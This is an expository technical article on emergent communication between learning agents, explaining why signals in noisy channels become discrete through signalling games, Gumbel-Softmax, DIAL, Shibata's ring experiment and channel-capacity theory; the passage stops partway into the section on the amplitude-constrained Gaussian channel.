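# Why learned signals between cooperating agents become discrete, and when they do not

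## Learned messages and the ways they can be discrete

Emergent communication is the study of signalling codes that artificial agents develop in training rather than being given. The agents are usually neural networks that work on a task together. Each observes only part of what the task requires, and a channel lets the output of one network become an input of another. These outputs mean nothing when training starts, but if training goes well they come to carry information that the receiving agent needs, and researchers can then inspect the code. A basic property of the code is whether it is discrete, like an alphabet, or continuous, like the height of mercury in a thermometer. In some experiments the signals settle into a few distinct values, although the channel could carry any real number. In others they stay spread out. This difference is hard to explain, partly because researchers use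 the word "discrete" for several properties that can occur separately.

### A sender, a receiver and four locations

The smallest useful case has two agents. A sender observes which of four equally likely locations holds a target, and a receiver, which cannot see the target, must go there. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver reaches the right location and 0 otherwise. This is a signalling game, a kind of game the philosopher David Lewis introduced to study coordination. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) credit Lewis's game with shaping much of the field. The game is still in use. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) have a speaker describe an image and a listener pick it out of a set of candidates, and reward both when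 the choice is right.

Without a message, the receiver can only guess, which gives an average reward of 1/4. With two distinguishable signals, the pair can earn up to 1/2, because the receiver can visit at most two places. Four signals are enough for a reward of 1.

Sending a message carries no penalty and does not itself change the environment. *Infinite use of finite means* (Hazra, Dixit and Sen, 2020) makes the same assumption explicit for a grid world where a stationary speaker sends instructions to a moving listener. Only the listener observes the messages, and they leave the environment unchanged. The reward can therefore shape the code only through what the receiver does. If a code becomes discrete when the task did not require it, one has to look for the cause in the channel or the training procedure.

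Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*. At each step, agent i computes a message mᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ) from its private observation oᵢ and its memory hᵢ. It combines the messages it receives into a summary cᵢ, for instance by averaging them, and draws its action from a policy πᵢ(oᵢ, cᵢ). The environment returns one reward for the team's joint action. In the simpler four-location game, the sender's f maps a location to a message, and the receiver's policy maps the message to a location. The formalism leaves the set M of possible messages to the designer, who can choose a set of four symbols or a space of real vectors.

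### Channels, and how agents learn to use them

Take the real vectors first. Suppose the sender emits two real numbers and the receiver computes its choice from them. Every operation from the sender's input to the receiver's output is then differentiable, so a training program can compute how the receiver's error L would change with a small change in the message m, and pass that back to the sender's parameters θ by the chain rule:

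∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂m) · (∂m/∂θ)

The sender therefore learns which way to move each number, as well as whether the message succeeded. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that such a vector is in effect another network layer, so the "two agents" amount to a single network with a bottleneck. Their example is DIAL, a 2016 system by Foerster and colleagues. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that CommNet, TarMAC and IC3Net, three much-cited designs for teams of agents, also exchange continuous vectors.

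In a symbol channel, the sender's last layer produces four scores s₁ to s₄, one per symbol, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The sender then draws one symbol at random with those probabilities and sends only that symbol. The draw breaks the chain of derivatives, because a small change in the scores nearly always leaves the symbol the same, which makes the derivative zero, and the derivative is undefined where the symbol changes.

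REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, gets round the break by using the reward alone. It rests on the identity

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇ log p(m)]

where R is the reward, p(m) is the probability of the symbol actually sent, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the sender's parameters. Suppose that for a target at location 2 the sender gives symbols A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It draws B, the receiver happens to go to location 2, and the reward is 1. The gradient of log p(B) with respect to the four scores is (−0.4, 0.7, −0.2, −0.1), and a step of size 1 along it lifts the probability of B from 0.30 to about 0.54. Had the receiver gone elsewhere, the reward of 0 would have left the scores alone. Either way the sender learns nothing about what C would have done.

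That is why the method is slow. Its gradient estimates are right on average but vary a great deal from draw to draw, and practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce this variance. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) observe in *The Concrete Distribution* that the same estimator also applies to continuous random variables, since it never differentiates through the message. An experimenter could therefore use REINFORCE to train a sender of real numbers, so the choice of channel is separate from the choice of training method. In practice, symbols tend to come with reinforcement learning and vectors with backpropagation, but an experiment that changes both the channel and the training method cannot show which change mattered.

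Between these two lies a technique that lets gradients pass through something close to a symbol. Maddison and colleagues arrived at it independently of Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, whose name for it has stuck. Both papers represent a symbol as a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). To draw a symbol with probabilities π₁ to π₄, one can add a random number gᵢ to each log πᵢ and take the largest sum, provided that the gᵢ come from the Gumbel distribution (gᵢ = −log(−log u), with u uniform between 0 and 1). Gumbel-Softmax replaces "take the largest" with a softmax at temperature τ:

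yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

With the probabilities above, let the random numbers come out as 0.37, 1.50, −0.19 and 0.67. The sums log πᵢ + gᵢ are then −0.55, 0.30, −1.80 and −1.63. B has the largest, so B is the symbol drawn on this occasion, although A was the more probable one beforehand. What the receiver gets depends on the temperature:

| Temperature τ | A | B | C | D |
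|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

At temperature 10 the vector is nearly uniform, and B's entry is barely larger than the others. At 0.1 the vector is effectively one-hot. Temperature affects only how much the largest entry exceeds the rest. Maddison and colleagues prove that, at any temperature, each symbol gets the largest entry with exactly its original probability, so over many draws A would still get it 40% of the time.

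The temperature also affects learning. According to Jang and colleagues, low temperatures give nearly one-hot samples but high-variance gradients, while high temperatures give smoother samples and lower-variance gradients, so they start high and cool to a small value above zero. On a benchmark where a network with categorical variables fills in the lower half of a handwritten digit, they report a test loss of 59.0 for their method and 73.1 for REINFORCE (lower is better). The task involved no agents, but it poses the same difficulty of differentiating through a choice.

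During training, a Gumbel-Softmax message is a vector of fractions. Two agents might in principle make some use of the fractions, though the Gumbel noise blurs them. Jang and colleagues round their samples to one-hot vectors only at evaluation. Their "straight-through" variant also rounds during training, sending the rounded vector forward and using the smooth one only to compute gradients. Hazra and colleagues use this variant for their speaker's messages and train the system as a whole with REINFORCE. In both variants, the designer chose the one-hot vectors and pushed the messages toward them by rounding or by lowering the temperature.

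### How much a message carries

The usual measure of the information sent through a channel is entropy, H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m), where p(m) is the probability of message m. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the sender uses a different message for each of the four locations, each message has probability 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits, because the answers to "Is it in the northern half?" and "Is it in the eastern half?" identify the location. If the sender uses one message for both locations 3 and 4, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the entropy falls to 1.5 bits, and the best average reward falls to 3/4.

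Message entropy is useful only if the messages depend on the target. A sender that ignored the target and picked one of four symbols uniformly at random would also produce 2 bits of entropy. The task depends on the mutual information between location and message, I = H(M) − H(M|L), where H(M|L) is the entropy that remains in the message once the location L is known. For a deterministic sender, H(M|L) is zero, so the mutual information equals the message entropy. Even then, the receiver may ignore the messages. Lazaridou and Baroni report a distinction between positive signalling, where messages reflect what the sender observes, and positive listening, where they affect what the receiver does.

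Entropy is a limited measure of discreteness because it ignores how messages are arranged in space. Four distinct vectors used equally often carry 2 bits whether they are close together or far apart. When a message can take any real value, the measured entropy also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the range into bins.

### Three properties under one name

A deterministic sender with only four inputs can produce at most four different messages, whatever the channel, so its messages would look discrete only because its inputs are. To see whether messages become discrete even when the inputs are continuous, suppose each location is a room and the sender sees the target's exact coordinates within it. The receiver still only has to enter the right room. A sender with a real-valued channel can pass the coordinates along, so that its messages form a spread-out cloud, or it can leave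 them out and send nearly the same vector for every target in a given room. Both codes earn the full reward, so the reward in this version of the game does not favour either one.

"Discrete" can mean that the channel admits only symbols. This is set by the channel's design, so it is true before training begins and remains true however badly training goes.

"Discrete" might also mean that messages cluster. The channel would accept any vector, but the agents use only a few small regions of the space. Human speech is a familiar example. Peters and colleagues remark that people speak through a continuous medium but need to divide it up to have common ground.

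"Discrete" might also mean that the messages lie close to one-hot vectors, with a separate axis for each cluster. This is a stronger condition than clustering. The table gives possible centres of the messages for each room under three codes, assuming that every message lies very close to its centre.

| Room | Clustered | Binary | Near one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.21, 0.34) | (0, 0) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
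| 2 | (0.18, 0.90) | (0, 1) | (0.02, 0.95, 0.02, 0.01) |
| 3 | (0.66, 0.41) | (1, 0) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.96, 0.02) |
| 4 | (0.83, 0.77) | (1, 1) | (0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.96) |

All three are discrete in the sense of clustering, carry 2 bits, and would let a competent receiver score 1. Only the last is close to one-hot. The binary code is fully discrete, but it gives (1, 1) to room 4 and (0, 0) to room 1, and neither is a one-hot vector. A channel two numbers wide could not hold a one-hot code for four rooms, because it has only two one-hot vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Messages near one-hot vectors are always clustered, but clusters can also form elsewhere.

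One-hot vectors can reflect a choice of notation rather than a finding about what agents learn. Programmers write symbols this way for convenience, and Maddison and colleagues note that multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix can turn it into any other fixed vector. In the foraging experiment in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), each agent, trained by reinforcement learning, sends one of the integers 0 to 3, and the receiving agent looks the integer up in its own table of four learned vectors, each sixteen numbers long. The designers imposed the discreteness completely, but the receiver's network works on the learned vectors, which are not one-hot. Conversely, if a sender ends in a softmax layer, its outputs are positive and sum to 1 by construction, so the one-hot vectors are the corners of the space of possible messages. Finding messages near those corners is therefore weaker evidence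 of learned discreteness than it would be in an unconstrained space.

### What the published record can and cannot show

In most of the literature on emergent communication, researchers choose a discrete channel in advance. Peters and colleagues list 131 publications with discrete channels, 22 with continuous ones and 12 that deal with both. The proportion partly reflects their interest in discrete language, and their literature search dates from June 2024, but more recent descriptions agree with it. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as a small vocabulary of tokens, one per time step, which agents learn to use entirely by reinforcement learning. In Vanderplaetse and colleagues' definition, agents start with a finite set of symbols and work out only how to combine them and what they mean.

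In a review of work up to August 2024, Chen and colleagues find that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who mostly want a team to perform well, have tended to let agents exchange continuous vectors. Researchers on emergent language have instead used one-hot messages, binary signals or other restricted formats. This is partly a reaction to the first group's results, since learned vectors are hard to interpret and real networks have limited bandwidth. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes systems that combine the two approaches, sending continuous messages during training so that gradients can flow and discretising them when the agents are deployed. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) describes how research with neural agents has gradually moved from continuous channels to discrete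 tokens, some of which still let gradients through, and objects that human communication is neither continuous nor differentiable.

Researchers have good reasons for imposing symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni argue that the discrete bottleneck makes such a simulation truly multi-agent, because it prevents each agent from accessing the other's internal states, and that symbols offer a way to connect the agents' code to human language. Many researchers also hope that a narrow symbolic channel will push agents towards compositional messages, in which parts such as "red" and "triangle" recombine. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, call this a key assumption of the field, and find that making messages discrete is not enough to make them compositional. They compare Gumbel-Softmax with a quantised channel, which replaces each vector the sender produces with the nearest vector in a learned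 codebook. The codebook vectors can change during training and need not be one-hot, but the designers still limit the sender to a fixed number of them.

None of this work is evidence that agents tend towards discrete codes, because a channel that can carry only one-hot vectors will carry them whether or not training succeeds. Imposed symbols also don't show that the sender has sorted its world into categories. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which a sender emits a single symbol to indicate which of two photographs is the target. The photographs show about 500 kinds of object. When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the game and tested the trained agents on blobs of random noise, the agents did nearly as well as on the photographs. The symbols apparently conveyed some comparison of shallow visual properties and had little to do with the kinds of object shown.

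Discreteness is imposed when the designer builds it into the channel or the training method, and emergent when intermediate values were available but the agents left them unused. The question is which conditions lead agents to cluster their messages when the channel allows intermediate values, and which lead them further, to messages near one-hot vectors. Possible causes include noise in the channel, a bounded range of signal values, the form of the reward, the number of things worth saying, and the training method. An experiment can help decide among these only if its channel can carry intermediate values, and it helps most when the sender observes more than the receiver needs to know, as with the coordinates inside the rooms.

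## Two experiments in which channel noise turned continuous signals into bits

Noise is the most obvious of these possible causes. In a noisy channel, a receiver can tell a few widely separated signals apart more easily than many close ones. Two experiments tested whether agents would learn to use a few widely separated signals when the channel could carry any real number. One trained the sender and receiver as separate reinforcement learners, and the other passed gradients from the receiver back to the sender. In both, the messages moved towards two extremes when the experimenters added noise.

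### Two signals on a ring

The older experiment, in Shibata's 2005 paper *Discretization of Series of Communication Signals in Noisy Environment by Reinforcement Learning*, places two agents on a ring of length 1.0. The sender stays at a fixed point. The receiver starts at a random position, observes only the signals, and has to reach the sender. Both agents get a reward if the receiver comes within 0.11 of the sender, and none if it overshoots. Thirty sensors, each tuned to a small stretch of the ring, give the sender the receiver's position. The sender emits two real numbers, one after the other, before the receiver moves. Each agent has its own recurrent network with ten hidden neurons, so it can carry information from the first signal to the second.

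The task resembles the game with four rooms, because the sender observes more than the receiver needs. Each move succeeds from a stretch of starting points 0.22 long. The starting points out of the sender's reach cover 0.78 of the ring, so the receiver needs four different moves to cover them. Two binary signals would be enough to pick one of the four. The channel doesn't require such a code, since each signal can take any value between −1 and 1.

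Shibata trained the agents with an actor-critic method, in which one output of each network (the critic) predicts the reward and another (the actor) sets the signal or the movement. Each agent learned from the reward alone, and no gradient passed between them. The receiver gets 2.5A + e + n, cut off at −1 and 1, where A is the sender's actor output, e is a random number within ±0.4 that lets the sender explore, and n is the channel noise. Shibata drew n uniformly from one of nine ranges, from ±0 (no noise) to ±1.6, and ran 50 simulations for each range.

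Without channel noise, the two signals varied irregularly with the receiver's position, yet the receiver could reach the sender in one move from anywhere. With noise of ±1.0, each signal stayed close to −1 or 1 and took intermediate values only near the boundaries between areas. Together, the two signals indicated which of four areas the receiver was in. This discreteness emerged as the agents learned independently. Shibata's later account, *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (2017), stresses that the agents had no instruction or option to discretise.

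The cut-off helps to explain why the two ends of the range were good values for a signal. With noise of ±1.0, and ignoring the exploration term, a signal of 1 arrives between 0 and 1, and half the time at exactly 1, because the cut-off reduces any higher value to 1. A signal of −1 arrives between −1 and 0. The receiver can always tell the two apart by their sign, whereas a signal of 0 can arrive anywhere from −1 to 1.

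With noise of ±1.6, the sign is no longer reliable. A signal of 1 can arrive as low as −0.6 and a signal of −1 as high as 0.6, and values between those two limits give the receiver no information. From a single signal, the receiver would mistake one end for the other 19% of the time. Sending the same bit twice would reduce this to 7%, but the sender could then name only two areas instead of four. In most runs at this level, the sender did give both signals the same content, so the noise had made the code redundant as well as binary.

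Shibata also measured how close the signals came to the two ends, on a scale from 0 (always 0) to 1 (always at −1 or 1). The average rose with the noise up to about ±1.0 and then fell slightly, and the scatter between runs shrank as the noise grew. Agents trained at ±1.0 also performed best when Shibata tested them with noise. Those trained with more noise did worse even in a quiet channel, so the strongest noise had disrupted learning. A sender that always emitted 1 would get a perfect score on this scale while conveying nothing, so one has to read the score together with the receiver's success.

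The "no noise" condition still contained some noise, because the exploration term remained and the receiver could not separate it from the signal. The experiment therefore compares weak noise with strong noise, which if anything reduces the contrast. A more serious limit is that the method did not extend to three signals, because the agents failed to divide the information among them. Shibata (2017) does not believe that noise alone explains the discreteness of language.

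### How DIAL sends a gradient through a noisy channel

Eleven years later, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of training agents to communicate. Both build on Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total reward that will follow each available action. In RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), a message is another action. The agent estimates a value for each symbol and sends the one with the highest estimate, except that 5% of the time it chooses at random. The designers impose the symbols, and no gradient passes between the agents.

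DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) uses real numbers during training and bits afterwards. One message goes through the following steps.

1. The sender's network outputs value estimates for its own actions and, separately, a real number m.
2. The channel adds Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ.
3. A logistic function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, giving m̂ = 1/(1 + e^−(m+n)).
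4. At the next time step the receiver takes m̂ as an input, estimates the values of its own actions, and acts.
5. The training program compares the receiver's estimate with the reward that follows, plus the best estimate for the step after that. The squared difference is the error.
6. The program computes how the error changes with m̂, passes this back through the logistic function, and adjusts the sender's parameters.
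7. Once training is over, the noise and the logistic function go. The channel transmits 1 if m is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

The discretise/regularise unit (DRU) adds noise to the signal and squeezes it during training, then applies a threshold after training. Foerster and colleagues set σ to 2 unless they state otherwise, and found this essential for good performance.

An example from the same work shows why the gradient helps. Two agents each see a random bit, the first sends one bit to the second, and the second acts. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the sum of the two observed bits and the action is even or odd. Until the second agent has learned what the message means, the average reward is 0 whatever the first one sends. RIAL therefore estimates a value of 0 for both symbols, so its average error is 0 and it has nothing to learn from. DIAL's gradient also depends on the second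 agent's observation and action, so the cases with +1 and −1 do not cancel. In a related game with coloured digits, RIAL kept fluctuating around poor solutions, while DIAL did far better.

### Why the messages move outwards

The logistic function is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so the effect of the same noise depends heavily on m. With σ = 2, a typical disturbance is 2 in either direction.

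| Message m | m̂ with noise of −2 | m̂ without noise | m̂ with noise of +2 | Chance that m̂ falls below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 0.13% |

The disturbance moves the output across three quarters of its range when m is 0, but by less than 0.02 when m is 6. Suppose the receiver chooses between two acts, and the sender uses m for one and −m for the other. If the receiver chooses according to whether m̂ is above 0.5, it is correct 84% of the time when m is 2 and 98% of the time when m is 4. Messages that are further apart therefore lead to more reward, so the gradient pushes the two messages apart.

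Without noise, this advantage disappears. Messages of 0.1 and −0.1 always arrive as 0.525 and 0.475, and a network can learn to act on that difference. Changing the messages to 6 and −6 would make the receiver's task a little easier but give it no new information.

The push also weakens as the messages move outwards, because the gradient is multiplied by the slope of the logistic function, m̂(1 − m̂), on its way back to the sender. This slope is 0.25 at the centre and about 0.0025 at m = 6. The messages therefore drift outwards until the gradient is small and moving further would gain little.

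Foerster and colleagues tested the effect of noise directly in the switch riddle. A warden takes one prisoner at a time, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch, where the prisoner may announce that everyone has visited. The whole team gets a reward of 1 if this is true and −1 if it is false. The switch is the only channel between prisoners. With three prisoners, agents trained with DIAL learned an optimal strategy, which used the position of the switch to record whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. The switch was modelled as a continuous message in training. The values that the agents learned to send gathered around the centre without noise and split into two groups with noise.

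Both versions kept the gradients and the logistic function, so neither of these was enough to separate the messages. The comparison is narrow, though, because it rests on a plot for one riddle, in which the third prisoner to arrive needs to know only one of two things. Shibata's evidence on this point is broader, with nine levels of noise and 50 runs at each.

Some later measurements support the account of how noise works. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) tested several discretising units in DIAL, keeping everything else the same. Five agents each received one of 256 numbers, broadcast a message, and had to decide whether they all had the same number. The only unit without noise applied the threshold during training and used the straight-through trick to get a gradient. Its raw outputs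 stayed within 0.5 of zero on average. The average distance from zero approached 1.8 with DIAL's unit and passed 2.0 with a variant that combined noise with a threshold during training.

Noise slowed learning. The team came close to the maximum reward after 5,000 training iterations with the noiseless unit, whereas with the noisy ones it began to improve only after about 15,000, when their outputs started to move away from zero. Until then, the noise mostly decided which bit the receiver got. The noiseless unit also produced perfectly discrete messages, but only because its designers had imposed the threshold from the start. In this comparison, noise explains how far the raw outputs were from zero, but not why the receiver got discrete messages.

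### More to say than one bit can hold

DIAL's real-valued channel can carry more information during training than afterwards. Foerster and colleagues studied the consequences in a game they call multi-step MNIST, after a collection of handwritten digits. Two agents each see one digit from 0 to 9 and must guess the other's, and each correct guess earns 0.5. The agents exchange one message per time step, and after training each message is a single bit. The last message arrives too late to use, so five steps allow four useful bits and two steps allow only one.

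Telling ten digits apart takes four bits. With only one bit, the sender can split the digits into just two groups, and the receiver can guess at best one digit in each group correctly, so it is right at most 20% of the time. During training, however, the sender can use values such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to separate three or more groups. This raises the reward, but the agents come to depend on differences that the threshold later removes. Foerster and colleagues call this over-encoding.

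They trained teams with σ at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and with two to five steps. They then divided the reward agents earned with thresholded messages by the reward they earned in training. A ratio below 1 means the agents earned less reward once their messages were turned into bits. At σ = 0.5, the ratio was about 0.7 with two steps and rose above 1 with five. It can exceed 1 because the threshold also removes the noise.

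A small amount of over-encoding could explain the figure of 0.7. A receiver that told three levels apart in training would be right 30% of the time, and 20% after thresholding, which gives a ratio of 0.67. With four bits available, ten digits fit into the sixteen possible codes, so intermediate values add little, and mild noise was enough to push the messages to the ends of the range. The channel never settled into clean bits without noise, but it always did with enough noise, even where intermediate values could have improved performance in training. These results come from three runs per setting, but they suggest that the noise needed for discrete messages depends on how much the task rewards sending more information.

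The same appendix roughly estimates the channel's capacity, but one number appears to be wrong. The logistic function rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as its input goes from about −4.6 to 4.6, so Foerster and colleagues take the usable range to be about 10. They require different messages to be six standard deviations apart and conclude that the channel can reliably carry two bits at σ = 2. Two bits would require four distinguishable values, but six standard deviations is 12, so even two values at opposite ends of the range are slightly too close together. They probably meant two values, or one bit. Their more detailed calculation gives the same result, with only two options distinguishable for σ above 2. By the six-deviation rule, σ = 0.5 leaves room for four values, which is why over-encoding was still possible at that setting.

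Nothing confines m itself to a range of 10, so a sender could use −20, 0 and 20. At σ = 2, the middle message would arrive between 0.01 and 0.99 about 98% of the time and the outer two almost never would, so a receiver could tell all three apart. Training is unlikely to find this code, because the logistic function is so flat at 20 that almost no gradient gets through. The limit of one bit is therefore partly a limit on what gradient training can find. Theorems on channel capacity treat the question more exactly for channels whose inputs are bounded.

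### What the designers built in

DIAL's discreteness was partly imposed, because a threshold turns each message into a bit at execution. Agents whose messages had stayed at the centre would also have sent bits, though perhaps useless ones. The two groups of messages seen in training are better evidence of learned discreteness, because the threshold was not in use then and intermediate values could get through.

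Even those groups depend on the logistic function. If the channel accepted any real number and always added noise of the same size, the sender could space its messages further apart instead of using fewer of them. With σ = 2, the values 0, 100, 200 and 300 would be easy to distinguish, as would any longer series with the same spacing. Foerster and colleagues describe noise as limiting how many values fit into a given range, and the logistic function as limiting the range. In the earlier experiment, Shibata's cut-off limited the range.

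The same recipe had already been used to produce binary codes. In *Discovering Binary Codes for Documents by Learning Deep Generative Models*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2011) trained a network to compress a document's word counts into a short code and reconstruct them from it. To make the code binary, they added Gaussian noise to the input of each code unit, before its logistic function. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues explain in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, that the units' activities split into two groups because this makes them resistant to the noise. The network was trained only to reduce reconstruction error, with no agents or reward. The effect in DIAL therefore seems to come from noise, a function with flat ends, and an objective that depends on getting information across, rather than from anything specific to communication or cooperation.

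The noise did not produce one-hot messages either. Each number in a DIAL message can move to either end of its range, so three numbers can give eight different codes, such as (1, 0, 1). RIAL's symbols are one-hot by design. Shibata (2017) describes DIAL, fairly, as centralised learning in a special structure. The ring experiment is better evidence that agents can arrive at a binary code without receiving each other's gradients, though it also has a designed cut-off and uses a much smaller task.

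### Noise when the signals are already discrete

Much of the later work on noise requires agents to use discrete symbols from the start, so it is about how noise affects a code whose symbols are already distinct.

Vanneste and colleagues gave each of ten agents one of two numbers and again asked whether all had the same one. For each message, the channel had a 50% chance of flipping one randomly chosen bit. Without noise, one bit is enough to distinguish two numbers. To correct a flipped bit, the agents need three, for instance 000 and 111, because a message with one wrong bit is still closer to the original than to the other codeword. Agents whose units added noise during training learned codes of this kind and scored between 9.84 and 9.91 out of 10. Agents with the noiseless unit scored 5.14, about what guessing would achieve, and sent the same messages for both numbers. Vanneste and colleagues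 suggest that the noise inside the units helped agents explore possible codes. If so, noise helps a team find a code as well as giving it a reason to prefer one.

*Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, by Vital, Sardinha and Melo, reports a similar effect on a larger scale. A sender describes a photograph in ten symbols from a vocabulary of twenty, and a receiver picks it out of a large set. REINFORCE trains both agents. The channel has a fixed probability of replacing each symbol with an "unknown" marker. The sender learns only whether the receiver chose correctly, not which symbols were lost.

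With 4,096 candidate photographs and a channel without noise, agents trained with noise and agents trained without it were both right 97% of the time. When the channel hid half the symbols on average, accuracy fell to 6% for the agents trained without noise and to 68% for those trained at this noise level. The latter were right about 75% of the time with five symbols hidden, roughly as often as the others were with one hidden. They had evidently spread the same information over several symbols. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* points out that they do this in advance, without detecting whether anything went wrong.

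Training with noise sometimes made agents do worse in the quiet channel. With only 16 candidates in training, agents that had learned with noise scored 27% there, against 39% for those that had learned without it. The difference disappeared when they trained with 1,024. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) objects that agents learn such redundancy against noise they have been trained to expect. Vital and colleagues' results only partly support this. At each noise level in testing, agents did about equally well whether they had trained with a quarter, half or three quarters of the symbols hidden, so the exact amount in training mattered little. But when the photographs were disturbed and the channel was quiet, agents trained with channel noise had no advantage.

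In *Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication* (Eloff, Räsänen and colleagues, 2021), the sender has to convey four attributes with five possible values each. It chooses up to eight speech sounds from the set a, e, i, o and u. A speech synthesiser turns them into audio, which then passes through simulated room echo and background noise. Because the sender chooses from a fixed set of sounds and does not control the sound wave itself, its signals are discrete by design, although the medium is continuous. Q-learning trains the sender, and the receiver learns from the correct answers.

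Agents trained in this noisy medium repeated themselves more than agents trained on bare symbols. Their messages averaged 2.68 repeated two-sound sequences, against 1.62, and 3.65 different sounds, against 4.07. In an unseen stairwell with background noise, the noise-trained agents identified 64% of the attributes and the symbol-trained agents 54%, although both receivers used the same fixed program to recognise the sounds. In silence, the noise-trained agents identified 95% and the symbol-trained agents almost 100%. Accuracy improved much more when the receiver could adapt how it recognised sounds. In a comparison with five-sound messages, such a receiver reached 96% in unseen rooms, against 71% with the fixed program.

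Eloff and colleagues also found it striking that two noise-trained senders with different receivers both favoured the sequence "oi". Both senders had started from the weights of the symbol-trained sender, which may explain part of the resemblance.

Noise can also make a discrete channel behave like a continuous one. *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise* (Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the sender's network outputs a number z between 0 and 1, but the channel accepts only, say, four symbols. The sender adds a random offset to z, rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and transmits the corresponding symbol, with 1 wrapping round to 0. Both agents use the same random number generator, so the receiver knows the offset and subtracts it from the rounded value. If z is 0.30 and the offset is 0.10, the sum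 is 0.40, which rounds to 0.50, and the receiver recovers 0.40. With an offset of −0.05, it recovers exactly 0.30. Over many messages, the error is spread evenly between −0.125 and 0.125, whatever the value of z. The receiver effectively gets z plus noise, so gradients can pass through the channel as they would through a continuous one.

For channels that corrupt the symbols themselves, Freed and colleagues also shuffle the symbols at random before transmission and unshuffle them on arrival, so that the errors no longer depend on the message. In a navigation task where each agent knew only the other's goal, the channel flipped 10% of the zeros and 5% of the ones in each 40-bit message. Agents trained by this method still learned to find their goals, though more slowly and less well than in a channel without noise. Agents that learned their messages by reinforcement learning failed. In a harder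 search task, both methods struggled even when errors were much rarer.

The noise in this scheme gives a sender no reason to use extreme values, because it is equally strong everywhere and the range wraps round, leaving no flat ends where a message would be safer. In DIAL and on Shibata's ring, by contrast, signals at the ends of the range suffered less from the noise than signals in the middle. Freed and colleagues measured task performance but not the distribution of z, so it is unknown whether their agents' signals clustered for some other reason.

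## When theory says a noisy channel should carry discrete signals

In the noise experiments, the messages moved to the ends of their range, but an experiment can't show whether that was the best use of the channel or only what training happened to find. Three older problems from information theory and control theory ask which messages are best, and each has been solved exactly, at least for the most part. They allow any real number as a message and involve no training, so any discreteness in a solution is there because it is optimal. All three problems have Gaussian noise, but only one has a strictly discrete optimum.

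### A bounded range

Suppose a sender transmits a number X between −A and A, and the receiver gets Y = X + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A therefore measures the range in units of the noise. The capacity of the channel is the largest mutual information that any distribution of messages can achieve:

C(A) = max I(X;Y), subject to |X| ≤ A

When a channel adds Gaussian noise and the signal's amplitude is limited, the sender does best by using only finitely many signal values instead of spreading its messages over the whole range. Smith proved this in 1971 and showed that the best distribution is unique and symmetric about zero. Dytso, Yagli and colleagues (2019) call this discrete result perhaps surprising in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel*.

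Let i(x) be the relative entropy between the distribution of outputs that follow message x and the overall distribution of outputs. It measures how distinctive x is to the receiver, and its average over the messages sent is the mutual information. At the optimum, i(x) equals the capacity C for every message in use and does not exceed C anywhere in the range. Otherwise, the sender could increase the mutual information by sending the more distinctive messages more often.

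The optimum must use finitely many messages. If it used infinitely many, they would have to crowd together somewhere, because the range is bounded. Gaussian noise makes i an analytic function, so its values on a crowded set of points determine its values everywhere, and i would have to equal C along the whole real line. But the slope of i at x is x minus the receiver's average estimate when x is sent, according to a formula that Barletta and Dytso (2026) use in *On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support*. That estimate never exceeds A, so i keeps rising beyond A and cannot be constant.

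Liu, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Support Transitions of the Amplitude-Constrained Gaussian Channel*, worked out how many messages are optimal when the range is small. Two messages, −A and A, are optimal up to A ≈ 1.666. Three are optimal from there to 2.907, four from there to 4.021, and five just above that. They also proved that three messages are still optimal at 2.786, where an earlier estimate had put the change from three to four. The table gives some of their values.

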